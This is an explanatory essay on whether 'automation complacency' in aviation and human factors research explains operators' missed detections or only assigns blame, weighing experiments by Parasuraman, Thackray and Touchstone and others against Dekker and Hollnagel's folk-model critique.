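# Automation complacency as a folk label: does the term explain behaviour or assign blame?

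## What automation complacency means and where the term came from

Automation complacency is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. Researchers use it when people supervising an automated system detect its failures less well than people doing the same job by hand. They usually attribute the difference to too little monitoring, meaning too few checks of the system or the raw data behind it. In ordinary speech, complacency has an older and less neutral sense, self-satisfied neglect. Accident investigators, pilots and scientists use the same word for both, which is partly why people have long argued about the term.

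On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 bound for Phoenix crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people and leaving one survivor. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that let a wing lift an aircraft at take-off speed, and had not gone through the taxi checklist that would have caught the omission. The aircraft's system for warning of this mistake was not working and gave no alarm. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the unused checklist and cited the failed warning as a contributing factor. In a NASA study, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) retells the case and adds a psychological cause, the crew's "complacent reliance on the airplane's automation".

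A miss like this raises two questions. One is how the crew's other work, the design of the warning and the crew's experience with it combined so that nobody noticed. The other is who is at fault. "The crew were complacent" looks like an answer to both, since it reads as both a cause and a reproach. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Linköping in Sweden, made a similar observation about "human error", which people use sometimes as a judgment, sometimes as a cause, and sometimes for a process or an effect.

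### A code for incident reports

The definition that later researchers quote most was first written to help classify incident reports. In April 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential channel through which pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else in American aviation could report hazards, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, supported it with a limited waiver of disciplinary action. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. In a sample of them, 62% came from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic control staff. Analysts removed the names, then summarised and classified each report for a computer database that researchers could search by descriptor.

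A database of that sort needs agreed codes. According to Prinzel, the same five researchers defined complacency in the system's coding manual as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance", with the non-vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a lapse. An analyst reading a pilot's letter could find evidence of the lapse but would usually have to infer the feeling. The word "may" also means that someone could be complacent and still vigilant. To call an assumption "unjustified", the analyst must judge what the crew had reason to believe.

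The word complacency never appears in the quarterly report itself. Billings and colleagues instead describe automation as a source of problems with warnings and alerts, and with coordination among people affected by automatic information transfer. In one of their examples, radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes on 16 May 1976. The indicator that should have alerted controllers to a frozen display failed at the same time, so their screens looked normal. A controller who trusted the screen would have falsely assumed a satisfactory system state. It is much less clear that the assumption would have been unjustified, because nothing on the screen gave a reason to doubt it.

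Writers on pilot safety kept closer to the everyday meaning. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992), which publishes aviation safety advice, defined complacency as being pleased with oneself and warned that this untroubled state leaves plenty of time for the mind to wander. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant, who observed that the everyday word often suggests wilful and ill-advised neglect. The coding manual's definition does not imply wilfulness, because a person can hold a mistaken assumption about a machine without having chosen to neglect it.

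By 1981 the word appeared so often in ASRS reports and accident analyses that Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, titled a conference paper "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Prinzel reports that Wiener defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". This definition shifts the emphasis from self-regard to expectation, since an operator may fail to expect trouble without feeling pleased with himself. Aerossurance attributes to the same paper a passage on how broadly the word had come to be used: experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency, which makes crews hurry through checklists, watch their instruments less closely, take shortcuts and use poor judgement.

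Wiener proposed that researchers begin work on complacency as a construct so that they could develop effective countermeasures, not that aviation drop the term. A construct is a concept, such as workload or trust, that researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly. For example, they infer workload from pilots' own ratings or from how quickly pilots respond to a second task. Wiener's proposal therefore required researchers to find something measurable that complacent operators do differently.

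### The first experiments

An early experiment gave the idea little support. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), whose study Prinzel summarises, had participants perform a simulated air traffic control task with or without an automated aid. The aid sent advisory messages to help resolve possible collisions between aircraft. It failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. The researchers expected people who had come to rely on such a dependable aid to miss its failures. Participants did respond slowly to the first failure, but they responded faster to the second, even though complacency should deepen the longer an aid works without trouble.

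Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh argued that the experiment had not created the right conditions for complacency, because the session was fairly short and participants had only one monitoring task. ASRS reports suggested that complacency develops mostly when a pilot has several jobs to do at once. They tested this in their own experiment and presented the results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

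Forty people took part across two experiments, which used a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants did two tasks by hand at the same time, managing the aircraft's fuel and doing a tracking task that required continuous small corrections, while an automated routine watched the engine instruments for malfunctions and corrected them. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and step in. The researchers measured how often participants did so.

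They varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. Prinzel puts the high level at 87.5% (14 of every 16 malfunctions) and the low level at 56.25% (9 of every 16). Reliability stayed at one level for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

Participants detected 33% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and detection was nearly perfect regardless of the automation's reliability.

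Session length probably doesn't explain why this experiment found an effect and Thackray and Touchstone's did not. Participants here also worked for two hours in total, in four 30-minute sessions, and the effect appeared after only 20 minutes. The competing tasks are a more likely explanation, and the second experiment directly supports it, because the deficit vanished when participants had nothing else to do. This result fits poorly with the idea that complacency is a trait an operator carries from one job to the next.

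Prinzel reports that participants did equally poorly whether reliability was constantly high or constantly low, and the researchers concluded that consistency was the main influence. People whose automated monitor missed nearly half of all malfunctions did about as badly as people whose monitor missed one in eight. If complacency means satisfaction, it is hard to see how the first group could have been so satisfied with their machine. One possible explanation is that people who overlook two thirds of a machine's failures do not find out how poor it is.

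In a second study in 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a simpler explanation, that participants missed failures because the instruments were away from the centre of the screen, where participants looked while doing the manual tasks. The researchers moved the automated task to the centre. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it inefficiently, while those whose automation had variable reliability did not, so the position of the display was not the whole cause.

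Parasuraman and colleagues took poorer detection under constant reliability as the sign that this condition had induced "complacency", a word they kept in inverted commas even in their title. This amounts to an operational definition, which equates a concept with the procedure for measuring it, so complacency in the 1993 study is the missed or late detection. These results did not require anyone to measure self-satisfaction or a low index of suspicion.

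This definition lets anyone with the same simulation repeat the measurement and compare scores, and the comparison between constant and variable reliability does not depend on the experimenter's opinion of the participants. But if complacency is defined as a low detection score, it cannot also explain that score. To claim that participants scored low because they were complacent, a researcher needs a second measurement, such as a record of how often each participant looked at the engine instruments.

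### A definition with monitoring in it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put that intermediate step into the working definition that many researchers now use, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The definition has three conditions: a human operator is monitoring an automated system, the operator monitors it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance, usually a failure that the operator misses or catches late. A missed failure alone doesn't establish complacency, because the operator may have checked as often as the standard requires. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends on a standard that the definition does not supply.

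The same review gives some reason to separate the research term from the everyday one. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency in both experts and beginners, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. Carelessness or smugness should vary more from person to person, though the finding does not show that everyone is affected equally.

They also distinguish complacency from automation bias, in which a person relies on the advice of an imperfect decision aid and so fails to act when the aid gives no prompt or acts on a wrong prompt. In their account, the two overlap and attention is central to both.

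### The folk model criticism

Prinzel wrote in 2002 that researchers agreed complacency was a serious problem but had little consensus on what it was or how best to measure it. Two years later, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that this was a fault in the concept itself. Hollnagel had by then studied people and machines as joint systems for two decades. Since then, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have traced their field's troubles, in *The ironies of human factors*, to the widely shared view of humans as components of work systems.

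A folk model, in Dekker and Hollnagel's sense, is an everyday notion that scientists use as an explanation without breaking it into measurable parts. The name recalls "folk psychology", the philosophers' term for the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and moods. Dekker and Hollnagel cite *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, in which Stephen Stich questions whether the everyday notion of belief has any place in a mature science of the mind. Their own criticism is narrower, since someone can explain a neighbour's behaviour by what she believes and wants and still doubt that an accident investigator can use "complacency" to explain why a crew missed a warning.

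Muir's 1994 definition, which Prinzel quotes, divides trust in machines into three expectations: that the machine will go on behaving as it has, that it will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities to the user. Researchers may well dispute the list, but they can ask operators about each expectation separately. They can also change a machine's competence while keeping its behaviour equally regular, and see whether the answers change. Defining complacency as self-satisfaction does not divide it into parts that can be tested this way. Self-satisfaction is another everyday word, and it is as hard to identify in a controller's behaviour as complacency.

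Dekker and Hollnagel make three charges against folk models, with automation complacency as their main example. First, folk models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large construct into more specific, measurable parts. Second, no possible observation could falsify them, so they escape the most important quality check in science. Third, people easily overgeneralise them to situations the models were never meant to cover.

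Dekker and Hollnagel advise human factors researchers to put less weight on inferred and uncertain states of mind and to concentrate on the characteristics of human performance. Parasuraman and colleagues had measured performance in their 1993 paper, which Dekker and Hollnagel list in their references. The two groups differ over whether anything is gained by inferring an operator's state from a detection score. Defenders of the construct reply that later studies measured monitoring directly. Critics have since made much the same complaint about "situation awareness", the field's term for an operator's grasp of what is going on.

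The word has stayed in use. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, opens by noting that the term is sometimes disputed and gives most of its space to the critics. In a March 2017 bulletin, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) described numerous reports, from several aviation professions, in which complacency seemed to be a significant factor. The bulletin also quotes a claim that complacency is harder to recognise than fatigue because everything appears to be going smoothly.

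## Explaining one label with another

Dekker and Hollnagel's first charge is that complacency is usually explained with another, equally broad term. SKYbrary lists some of the definitions in the literature: overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a trait that can reduce awareness of danger, confidence plus contentment, a low index of suspicion, an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state, and loss of situation awareness combined with unpreparedness to react in time when the system fails. *Human factors and folk models* cites both Parasuraman's experiment and books written for pilots, including Kern's *Flight Discipline*, so the charge seems aimed at training as well as research.

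The seven answers mean different things. A trait stays with a person from job to job, while a state can come and go within a shift. Overconfidence concerns oneself and a low index of suspicion concerns the machine, so a self-doubting pilot could easily trust the machine too much without being overconfident. The last answer, being unprepared to react in time when the system fails, is hardly a state of mind and is very nearly the event that the investigator set out to explain. An investigator could find the same crew complacent under one definition and not under another, and would have no way of telling which finding was right.

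Innes-Jones's paper, as Aerossurance quotes it, adds boredom, overreliance, trust in automation, workload and attention to the terms writers have used to define complacency. It also lists the symptoms of complacency that accident reports suggest, and overconfidence is on both lists. Overconfidence can be a symptom only if complacency is something else that produces it. If the two are the same, finding an overconfident pilot does not reveal any further condition behind the overconfidence.

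Every definition replaces a word with other words, but Dekker and Hollnagel object that the new words here name things no easier to observe than complacency itself. They want researchers to start from a model that describes the essential parts of the performance, and then use its parameters to decide what to measure. For a controller watching a radar screen, such a model might include how often she looks at each aircraft, how far an aircraft must stray before she acts, and how long she then takes to act. Researchers can record each of these separately, and a controller can do well on one and badly on another. Self-satisfaction has no such parts, and SKYbrary points out that nobody has described a psychological mechanism by which it arises and then leads to a lack of vigilance.

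This criticism applies more to some of the seven definitions than to others. Wiener's "low index of suspicion" is an expectation about how often something will go wrong. A researcher can at least begin to measure it by asking an operator how many failures she expects in the next hundred cases and comparing her answer with the machine's record. The expectation becomes part of an explanation once someone shows that operators who expect fewer failures also check less often.

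### The sleeping power of opium

Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) ends with a mock ceremony in which examiners test a candidate for admission to the medical profession. When they ask why opium makes people sleep, he delights them by replying in bad Latin that it contains a sleeping power, whose nature is to dull the senses. The joke is that he has only turned the verb in the question into a noun. Anyone who could ask the question already knew that opium had the power to cause sleep.

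Dekker makes the same complaint about "human error" in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007), a critique of counting errors to measure safety. He borrows two characters from Galileo's dialogues on astronomy. Simplicio says that errors come from causes such as fatigue, workload, poor communication and flawed decision making. Sagredo objects that a flawed decision is itself an error, so Simplicio has offered "not causal explanation, but simply relabeling". He also asks why poor decisions should cause errors rather than the other way round.

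Sagredo's objection holds only where "poor decision" and "error" are two names for one act. Fatigue is also on Simplicio's list, and an investigator can work out from a duty roster how long a pilot had been awake without knowing whether the pilot made a mistake. A poor decision can also cause a later error if the two are separate events. If a captain decides to skip a checklist and then takes off with the flaps in the wrong position, the order of events shows which caused which.

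Dekker applies the argument to complacency in the air safety magazine *HindSight* (2016). He imagines someone asking why a pilot lost situation awareness and being told that the pilot was complacent. When the questioner asks how anyone knows that, the answer is that the pilot lost situation awareness. This circle is harder to notice than Molière's because it uses two labels, so the first answer seems to add something new. Some of the writers in SKYbrary's sample define complacency as loss of situation awareness, and under that definition the first answer only repeats what it was meant to explain.

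Dekker credits the warning to John Flach, an American psychologist. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, did warn of circular reasoning, but his abstract describes a circle involving only situation awareness, which appears "as the cause of itself". Dekker may have added complacency to the dialogue.

Flach bases his argument on the psychologist Benton Underwood's distinction between concepts that describe a phenomenon and concepts that name its cause. He thinks situation awareness is valuable as a description, because it prompts researchers to look for ways a machine's design affects performance. As a cause, he calls it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". The distinction also applies quite well to complacency. "Automation complacency" is a convenient name for the gap in detection that the 1993 experiment found between constant and variable reliability, but using the name to explain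 why the gap arose mistakes a description for a cause.

The first step in Dekker's dialogue could still be true, because people who seldom check their instruments often know less about what is going on. A researcher could count a pilot's glances at an instrument in a simulator, then pause the simulation and ask what the instrument had shown. If pilots who glanced less also knew less, "he lost track because he wasn't checking" would be an ordinary causal claim supported by evidence. The dialogue goes wrong at the second step, where the only evidence for the cause is the effect.

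### Two missing links

An investigator who writes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent still needs to show which things the crew did or said amount to complacency, and how complacency led them to miss the warning.

Observers who skip the first link can disagree without finding out why. Dekker describes a study by Hollnagel and René Amalberti in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched controllers at work and classified their errors. Although both groups had been trained in the same method, they recorded different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared in both sets of records. The psychologists tended to attribute errors to mental causes, such as a lapse of attention, while the controllers pointed to displays, staffing and time. The controllers being observed said that some of the "errors" were deliberate strategies for handling problems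 they saw coming. The study was about errors in general, but an observer who infers complacency also has to infer a state of mind from behaviour, and has less guidance for doing so.

In September 2014 two US Navy F/A-18C jets collided over the western Pacific after taking off from an aircraft carrier. Search crews rescued one pilot but never found the other, and both aircraft sank in water kilometres deep. After the Navy's investigation, Vice Admiral Mike Shoemaker said that the dead pilot should have exercised more situational awareness, which here meant looking outside instead of relying only on the cockpit instruments. This is a claim about where the pilot was looking just before he died, but Dekker mentions no record of that in his account of the case in HindSight. The investigators may have had evidence, such as the surviving pilot's testimony, but readers cannot tell what it was from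 the term "situational awareness".

A miss is also weak evidence about monitoring. SKYbrary explains that detection depends on how clearly a signal stands out from background noise and on how much evidence a person wants before acting. The entry also says that detection does not depend on how people sample their displays, which is too strong, since nobody notices a change on a dial they never look at. So an operator may miss a failure because the signal was faint, because she was waiting to be sure, or because she did not look. Only the last is complacency in the researchers' sense, and the miss alone is not enough to tell which of the three occurred.

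The second link, from the state to the outcome, can be missing even when the first is sound. In the Miami radar failure of 1976, the controllers' frozen screens looked normal. Suppose one of the controllers was pleased with himself and had told a colleague so. An investigator would then have good evidence of self-satisfaction but still no explanation, because a worried controller would have seen the same normal screen. The investigator would also need to name something that a less satisfied controller would have done, such as telephoning a neighbouring centre to compare positions, and show that it would have exposed the fault in time.

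### One missed alarm, described twice

Suppose an operator at a chemical plant supervises an automatic controller that fills a tank and shuts the inlet valve when the liquid reaches a set level. One night the valve sticks open. A high-level alarm comes on, the operator does nothing for nine minutes, and the tank overflows. The plant states in its report that the operator had become complacent about tank alarms.

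Now suppose someone checks the records. The alarm appeared as one more amber line at the bottom of a list that already held thirty, with the same tone as every other alarm in the room. The operator was on the phone with a maintenance engineer while restarting a pump by hand, using a window that covered the alarm list. The same tank alarm had sounded 40 times in the previous month. In 38 of those cases, foam had set off the sensor and the level reading had dropped back by itself within two minutes. The operator had learned from experience that this alarm needed action about one time in twenty, and that a short wait would usually show whether it did.

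An engineer could have written nearly all of the second description the day before the overflow, because it comes from the screen layout, the pump procedure and the alarm log. Each part also suggests a change the plant could try: giving the alarm its own tone, keeping the list visible during pump restarts, or replacing the sensor. If the plant replaced the sensor and operators still ignored the alarm as often as before, the false alarms were not the main reason they ignored it.

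In the longer description, a habit of waiting two minutes accounts for the first two minutes of delay but not the other seven. The pump and the telephone call may account for those, and the investigator could check by looking at other nights when operators restarted the pump. It may also be that nothing in the records explains them. The word "complacent" hides this gap because it applies equally well to all nine minutes, as it would to a delay of any length.

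A detailed description of an accident does not by itself explain it, because most of the circumstances listed will have made no difference. To find the ones that did, the investigator has to compare the night of the accident with nights on which operators caught the alarm.

The second description still includes a state of mind. The operator had formed an expectation from the earlier alarms, which is a fairly exact case of Wiener's low index of suspicion. But the investigator can now tell where the expectation came from and how strong the grounds for it were. The charge of substitution does not by itself rule out explanations that include such states.

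### What a disposition can explain

Molière's candidate does give a little information when he says that opium has a sleeping power. He attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the wine the doctor mixed it with or the late hour, and he could have been wrong. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. Glass is fragile, meaning it tends to break when struck, and sugar is soluble, meaning it tends to dissolve. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile implies that a light knock was enough and that a steel cup would have survived.

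Such a statement is informative because people can identify the disposition without waiting for the event. They can test another glass from the same box, or another spoonful from the same bag of sugar. A defender of the term "complacency" can argue the same way. "She missed the failure because she was complacent" might mean that the operator had been checking the system only rarely for hours and would probably have missed any failure. An investigator with a recording of her eye movements from earlier in the shift could test this.

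Inferring a cause from the event it explains isn't always circular. A householder who finds a puddle under the sink concludes that a joint is leaking, and explains the puddle by the leak. The puddle is the only evidence so far, but the explanation is legitimate because a leak has other consequences that the householder can check, such as whether a drop forms at the joint after the pipe is dried. Complacency would be a legitimate explanation in the same way if its defenders specified what complacent operators do besides missing things.

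Sugar dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, so calling it soluble means little until someone names the liquid. In the 1993 experiments, participants missed most failures only when the automation's reliability was constant and they had other tasks to do. A claim that an operator is disposed to miss failures should likewise describe the operator's other tasks and the automation's reliability record, but "the operator was complacent" mentions only the person.

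The substitution charge is strong against the 1976 coding manual and most of SKYbrary's seven definitions, but much weaker against Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. They replace self-satisfaction with a shortfall in monitoring, which they attribute to how people divide their attention among competing tasks. Researchers can count both the tasks and the looks at an instrument. Even if the review's account of attention is wrong, it does more than replace one broad term with another.

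A reader who meets "complacency" in a paper or an accident report can ask whether there is any evidence of that state apart from the miss. The 1993 detection scores don't provide any, because they measure only the misses. The experiment still explains something, since the researchers set the automation's reliability and the number of tasks and could see what difference each made. But that explanation works just as well without the word "complacency".

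Prinzel's account of the Detroit crash, with its "complacent reliance" on automation, needs such evidence too. The unused checklist suggests that the crew did not check the flaps, but it does not show that they were leaving the job to the warning system, because a crew interrupted while taxiing might also have left the checklist unused. Evidence of reliance would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the crew's habits on earlier flights or what they said to each other before take-off.

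## Whether the idea can be shown false

Dekker and Hollnagel's second charge is that no possible observation could count against complacency as an explanation. They apply a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, citing his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in *Human factors and folk models*. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if someone can describe in advance a possible observation that would show it to be wrong. Nobody has to have made the observation, but the theory's supporters must accept that it would count against it.

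Popper gave Alfred Adler's psychology as one example of a theory that cannot be shown false. Adler traced much of what people do to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. The theory fits both men equally well, so nothing either man does can test it.

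Accident investigators can use complacency as an explanation in the same way. Whether a crew ignores a warning or silences it at once and carries on, an investigator can say that they were too comfortable to take it seriously. A crew that catches the fault doesn't refute the idea either, because under the 1976 coding manual's definition, self-satisfaction only "may" make people less vigilant.

### Concepts and the claims people make with them

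Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that this criticism misunderstands what a construct is. They argued that a construct such as workload is not a statement of fact, so only a hypothesis that uses it can be false. For example, researchers can test the claim that pilots' workload rises when the autopilot disconnects.

They are right that a bare concept is neither true nor false, but a concept can still fail through the claims people make with it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston. When it became clear that metals gain weight as they burn, some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Chemists eventually gave up the concept because claims about it kept failing or needing repairs of this kind. Dekker and Hollnagel can accept the point about bare concepts and still ask which claims about complacency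 its users would ever give up.

The 2008 paper defends situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. It does not defend complacency, although that was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example and Parasuraman had led the 1993 experiment on it. Parasuraman and colleagues point to a large body of experiments on the three constructs. They argue that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings, with computer models as a supplement, and that each is distinct from performance. That distinction is harder to argue for complacency, because the detection scores from the 1993 experiment are a measure of performance.

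Researchers and investigators use "complacency" to make at least three claims: that people detect fewer failures when a machine does the work, that trusting a machine makes people check it less, and that a particular operator missed a particular failure because she was complacent. Very different observations would count against each claim.

### Two experiments that found no difference

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, of the Federal Aviation Administration's medical research institute in Oklahoma City, looked twice before 1993 for an effect of complacency on detection. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1982), sixteen experienced controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and pressed a button whenever an aircraft's displayed altitude went outside set limits. Half then corrected the altitude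 themselves. The other half had to correct it only if the computer failed to do so within a minute, and the computer never failed.

The researchers defined complacency as a feeling of well-being or security that a smoothly running system produces. They predicted that the controllers with the computer would feel more of it and therefore notice altitude changes more slowly. Those controllers were a little slower on average, but with eight people in each group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. One person in each group missed one altitude change, and nobody else missed any.

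Thackray and Touchstone suggested two explanations. The computer may not have made anyone more complacent, because the task was already very passive without it. Or the controllers with the computer may have been more complacent, but their training kept them attentive.

The appeal to training illustrates Dekker and Hollnagel's objection. Thackray and Touchstone had asked the controllers how attentive, tired, tense and bored they felt, but not how secure, so complacency could have risen without showing in the data. But the explanation is not empty, because they reasoned from it that if training had protected the controllers, people without training might have shown the difference.

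In their next experiment on the question, reported in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), Thackray and Touchstone had forty untrained university students watch sixteen aircraft moving along two flight paths. The students' hardest task was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. For half the students, a computer aid announced such pairs. The researchers told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of their job.

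The two-hour session included 24 such pairs, and the aid announced 22. It missed one about 15 minutes in and another in the last 15 minutes. The researchers predicted that students with the aid would find these two pairs more slowly than students without it, would miss more of them, and would do worst near the end, after coming to depend on the aid.

Students with the aid found 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without it found 36 of the same 40. In both groups, students overlooked these pairs only in the last half hour. Students with the aid were slower to find the first pair it missed, taking 28.2 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for students without it. For the second pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, too close to tell apart.

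The faster response to the second failure that Prinzel summarises was therefore an improvement of about two seconds. The gap between the groups closed mainly because the students without the aid slowed down. Thackray and Touchstone had seen the same slowing in earlier studies and attributed it to fatigue.

The experiment also included a rough measure of monitoring. Occasionally an aircraft's altitude changed to three Xs, and the aid did not announce the change. Both groups noticed the Xs equally quickly, and neither slowed down over the two hours. Students with the aid were evidently still scanning the screen. They may have compared altitudes less often, since the aid had taken over that task, but how quickly they noticed the conspicuous Xs would not show this.

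These results contradict the prediction that the harm from an aid grows with time. They are weaker evidence that an aid does no harm at all, because each student faced only one late failure, and with 20 students per group the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference.

### Rescue or new prediction

Thackray and Touchstone suggested afterwards that the students had taken their role as a backup seriously and had worked hard at it. The two groups gave similar ratings of their own effort and attentiveness, which fits this explanation. Thackray and Touchstone also warned that complacency might still be a problem in longer sessions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh later attributed the result to the short session as well, and to the lack of other tasks.

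Popper allowed scientists to keep a theory after a failed prediction by adding a condition to it, provided that the condition led to new tests which the theory could also fail. Giving phlogiston a negative weight explained the one awkward result but led to no new tests. Adding the condition that people miss automation failures only when they have other work to do is different, because a researcher can check whether people with no other work also miss them.

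The 1993 experiment tested the explanation, which would have failed if participants had done as well with other tasks as without them. They did far worse with other tasks, so the explanation was a real prediction and not just a way to save the idea from contrary evidence.

The 1993 experiment used a different simulation, so it didn't establish that extra work would have made the 1989 students miss more failures. It also narrowed the claim about detection to say that people miss more failures when the automation is consistent and they are busy with something else. Someone who says that supervising a dependable machine makes people complacent, without mentioning their other work, still has to explain the 1989 result.

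A later repetition of the 1993 experiment could also have shown the narrower claim false. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto reported it in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). They used the same flight simulation, three tasks and reliability levels, with 24 participants, six in each condition. They also recorded eye movements thirty times a second and asked participants after each half-hour session how much they trusted the automation.

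As in the 1993 study, participants whose automation had constantly high reliability detected the fewest failures. But participants with constantly low reliability did about as well as those whose automation varied in reliability, whereas in 1993 they had done about as badly as the high-reliability group. Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that an unreported detail of the original procedure explains the difference. If it does not, the 1993 conclusion that consistency matters more than the level of reliability is wrong, at least for automation that fails nearly half the time.

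### Whether trust lowers monitoring

Many writers explain the detection gap by trust. *Designing for Doubt* (UXmatters, 2026), an article about the design of AI tools, calls trust the prerequisite of complacency. It describes trust as an attitude and complacency as the behaviour that can follow, when people check less because they believe the system doesn't need checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggested in 1993 that part of their results might be explained by trust rising and falling with the automation's successes and failures, but they did not measure trust.

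Bagheri and Jamieson found no reliable difference in average trust ratings among the four conditions, so the participants who missed the most failures were not clearly the ones who trusted the automation most. But they calculated that their test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference.

Trust ratings did correlate with behaviour across the whole experiment. Higher trust went with lower detection (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 none) and with longer gaps between looks at the engine gauges (0.34). Trust therefore shared about 15% of its variation with detection and about 12% with the gaps.

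It is also uncertain whether high trust led to low monitoring or the reverse. Participants were not told when they had missed a failure, so someone who seldom looked at the gauges would have seen few failures and might have rated the automation highly for that reason.

Bagheri and Jamieson found a second reason for doubt in participants' eye movements. Participants whose automation was constantly highly reliable left longer gaps between looks than anyone else, and longer gaps correlated with lower detection (−0.57). But the gaps grew only during the first half hour, then shrank towards those of the other groups. If long experience of a reliable machine lulls people, the gaps should have kept growing or at least stayed long. The same participants also tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with self-satisfaction. The researchers concluded that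 their data on attention, trust and self-confidence appeared to contradict the complacency explanation that the detection scores alone would suggest.

Someone using the working definition in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* could read the same data as evidence of complacency. Participants looked less often and missed more, which is most of what that definition requires. The definition doesn't mention self-satisfaction or a steady decline. The results therefore count against the idea that complacency is a contented state that deepens with time, but they are compatible with the idea that it is a shortfall in monitoring. Whether the experiment refuted complacency depends on which of these ideas is meant.

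Two studies at Old Dominion University gave trust more support. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures. In one of the studies, they also had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People who said they trusted automation more, had more confidence in it and used it more often monitored less well.

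Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found in both studies that as a system became more reliable, trust rose and monitoring got worse. This pattern alone does not show that trust made monitoring worse. More reliable automation gives people more reason to trust it and fewer failures to practise on, so reliability could have caused both changes separately. Monitoring also declined as participants gained experience of the system, whereas the gaps between looks in Toronto had begun to shrink after half an hour. Participants also did much worse on displays that demanded more thought.

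A more direct test would change trust and keep the machine the same. A researcher could tell half the participants that an aid catches 99% of faults and the other half that it catches 80%, then give both groups the same aid and record how often they check it. If the first group trusted the aid more but checked it just as often, that would count against the claim that trust lowers monitoring. The claim can therefore be shown false, and on this evidence it is less secure than the UXmatters article suggests.

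The model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* includes trust as only one influence on complacency, which it attributes to the interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. Almost any experimental result could fit a list that broad, since a researcher who finds no effect of trust can attribute this to the situation or the display. The review reasonably presents the model as a heuristic framework for further research. The model becomes testable once someone specifies how much each influence should matter and under what conditions.

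### One operator and one missed failure

Dekker and Hollnagel's charge is strongest against the claim, made in accident reports, that a particular operator missed a particular failure because of complacency. Researchers running an experiment can compare groups under conditions they have set, but an accident investigator has one event, knows how it ended, and often has no evidence of the operator's state except the miss itself.

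Records could still refute such a claim. In the case of the overflowing tank, the control room's software might have logged each time the operator opened the alarm list. If she opened it as often that night as on nights when she caught the same alarm, she had not reduced her monitoring. If she opened it while the alarm was showing and then did nothing, the investigator needs to explain her decision not to act rather than a failure to look. And if the next check required by the plant's procedure was not due until after the tank overflowed, checking as often as the procedure required would not have prevented the overflow.

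Each of these findings counts against complacency only if the investigator has decided how much checking was enough. Neville Moray, a psychologist whose argument Bagheri and Jamieson set out to test, pointed out that even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some signals. In the Toronto simulation, a participant had ten seconds to notice a failure. If she looks at the gauges only every 20 seconds because the other tasks need the rest of her time, a failure that begins at a random moment has a one in two chance of still being on display when she next looks, so she will miss half of all failures however carefully she looks.

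More generally, if a failure is visible for *d* seconds and the operator looks every *T* seconds, with *T* longer than *d*, her chance of catching it is *d*/*T*. She could raise it by looking more often, but she would have less time for her other work. Whether 20 seconds is too long therefore depends on how much her other tasks matter, which the calculation leaves out. Bagheri and Jamieson had no standard for how often their own participants should have looked, and said that more general conclusions would need one.

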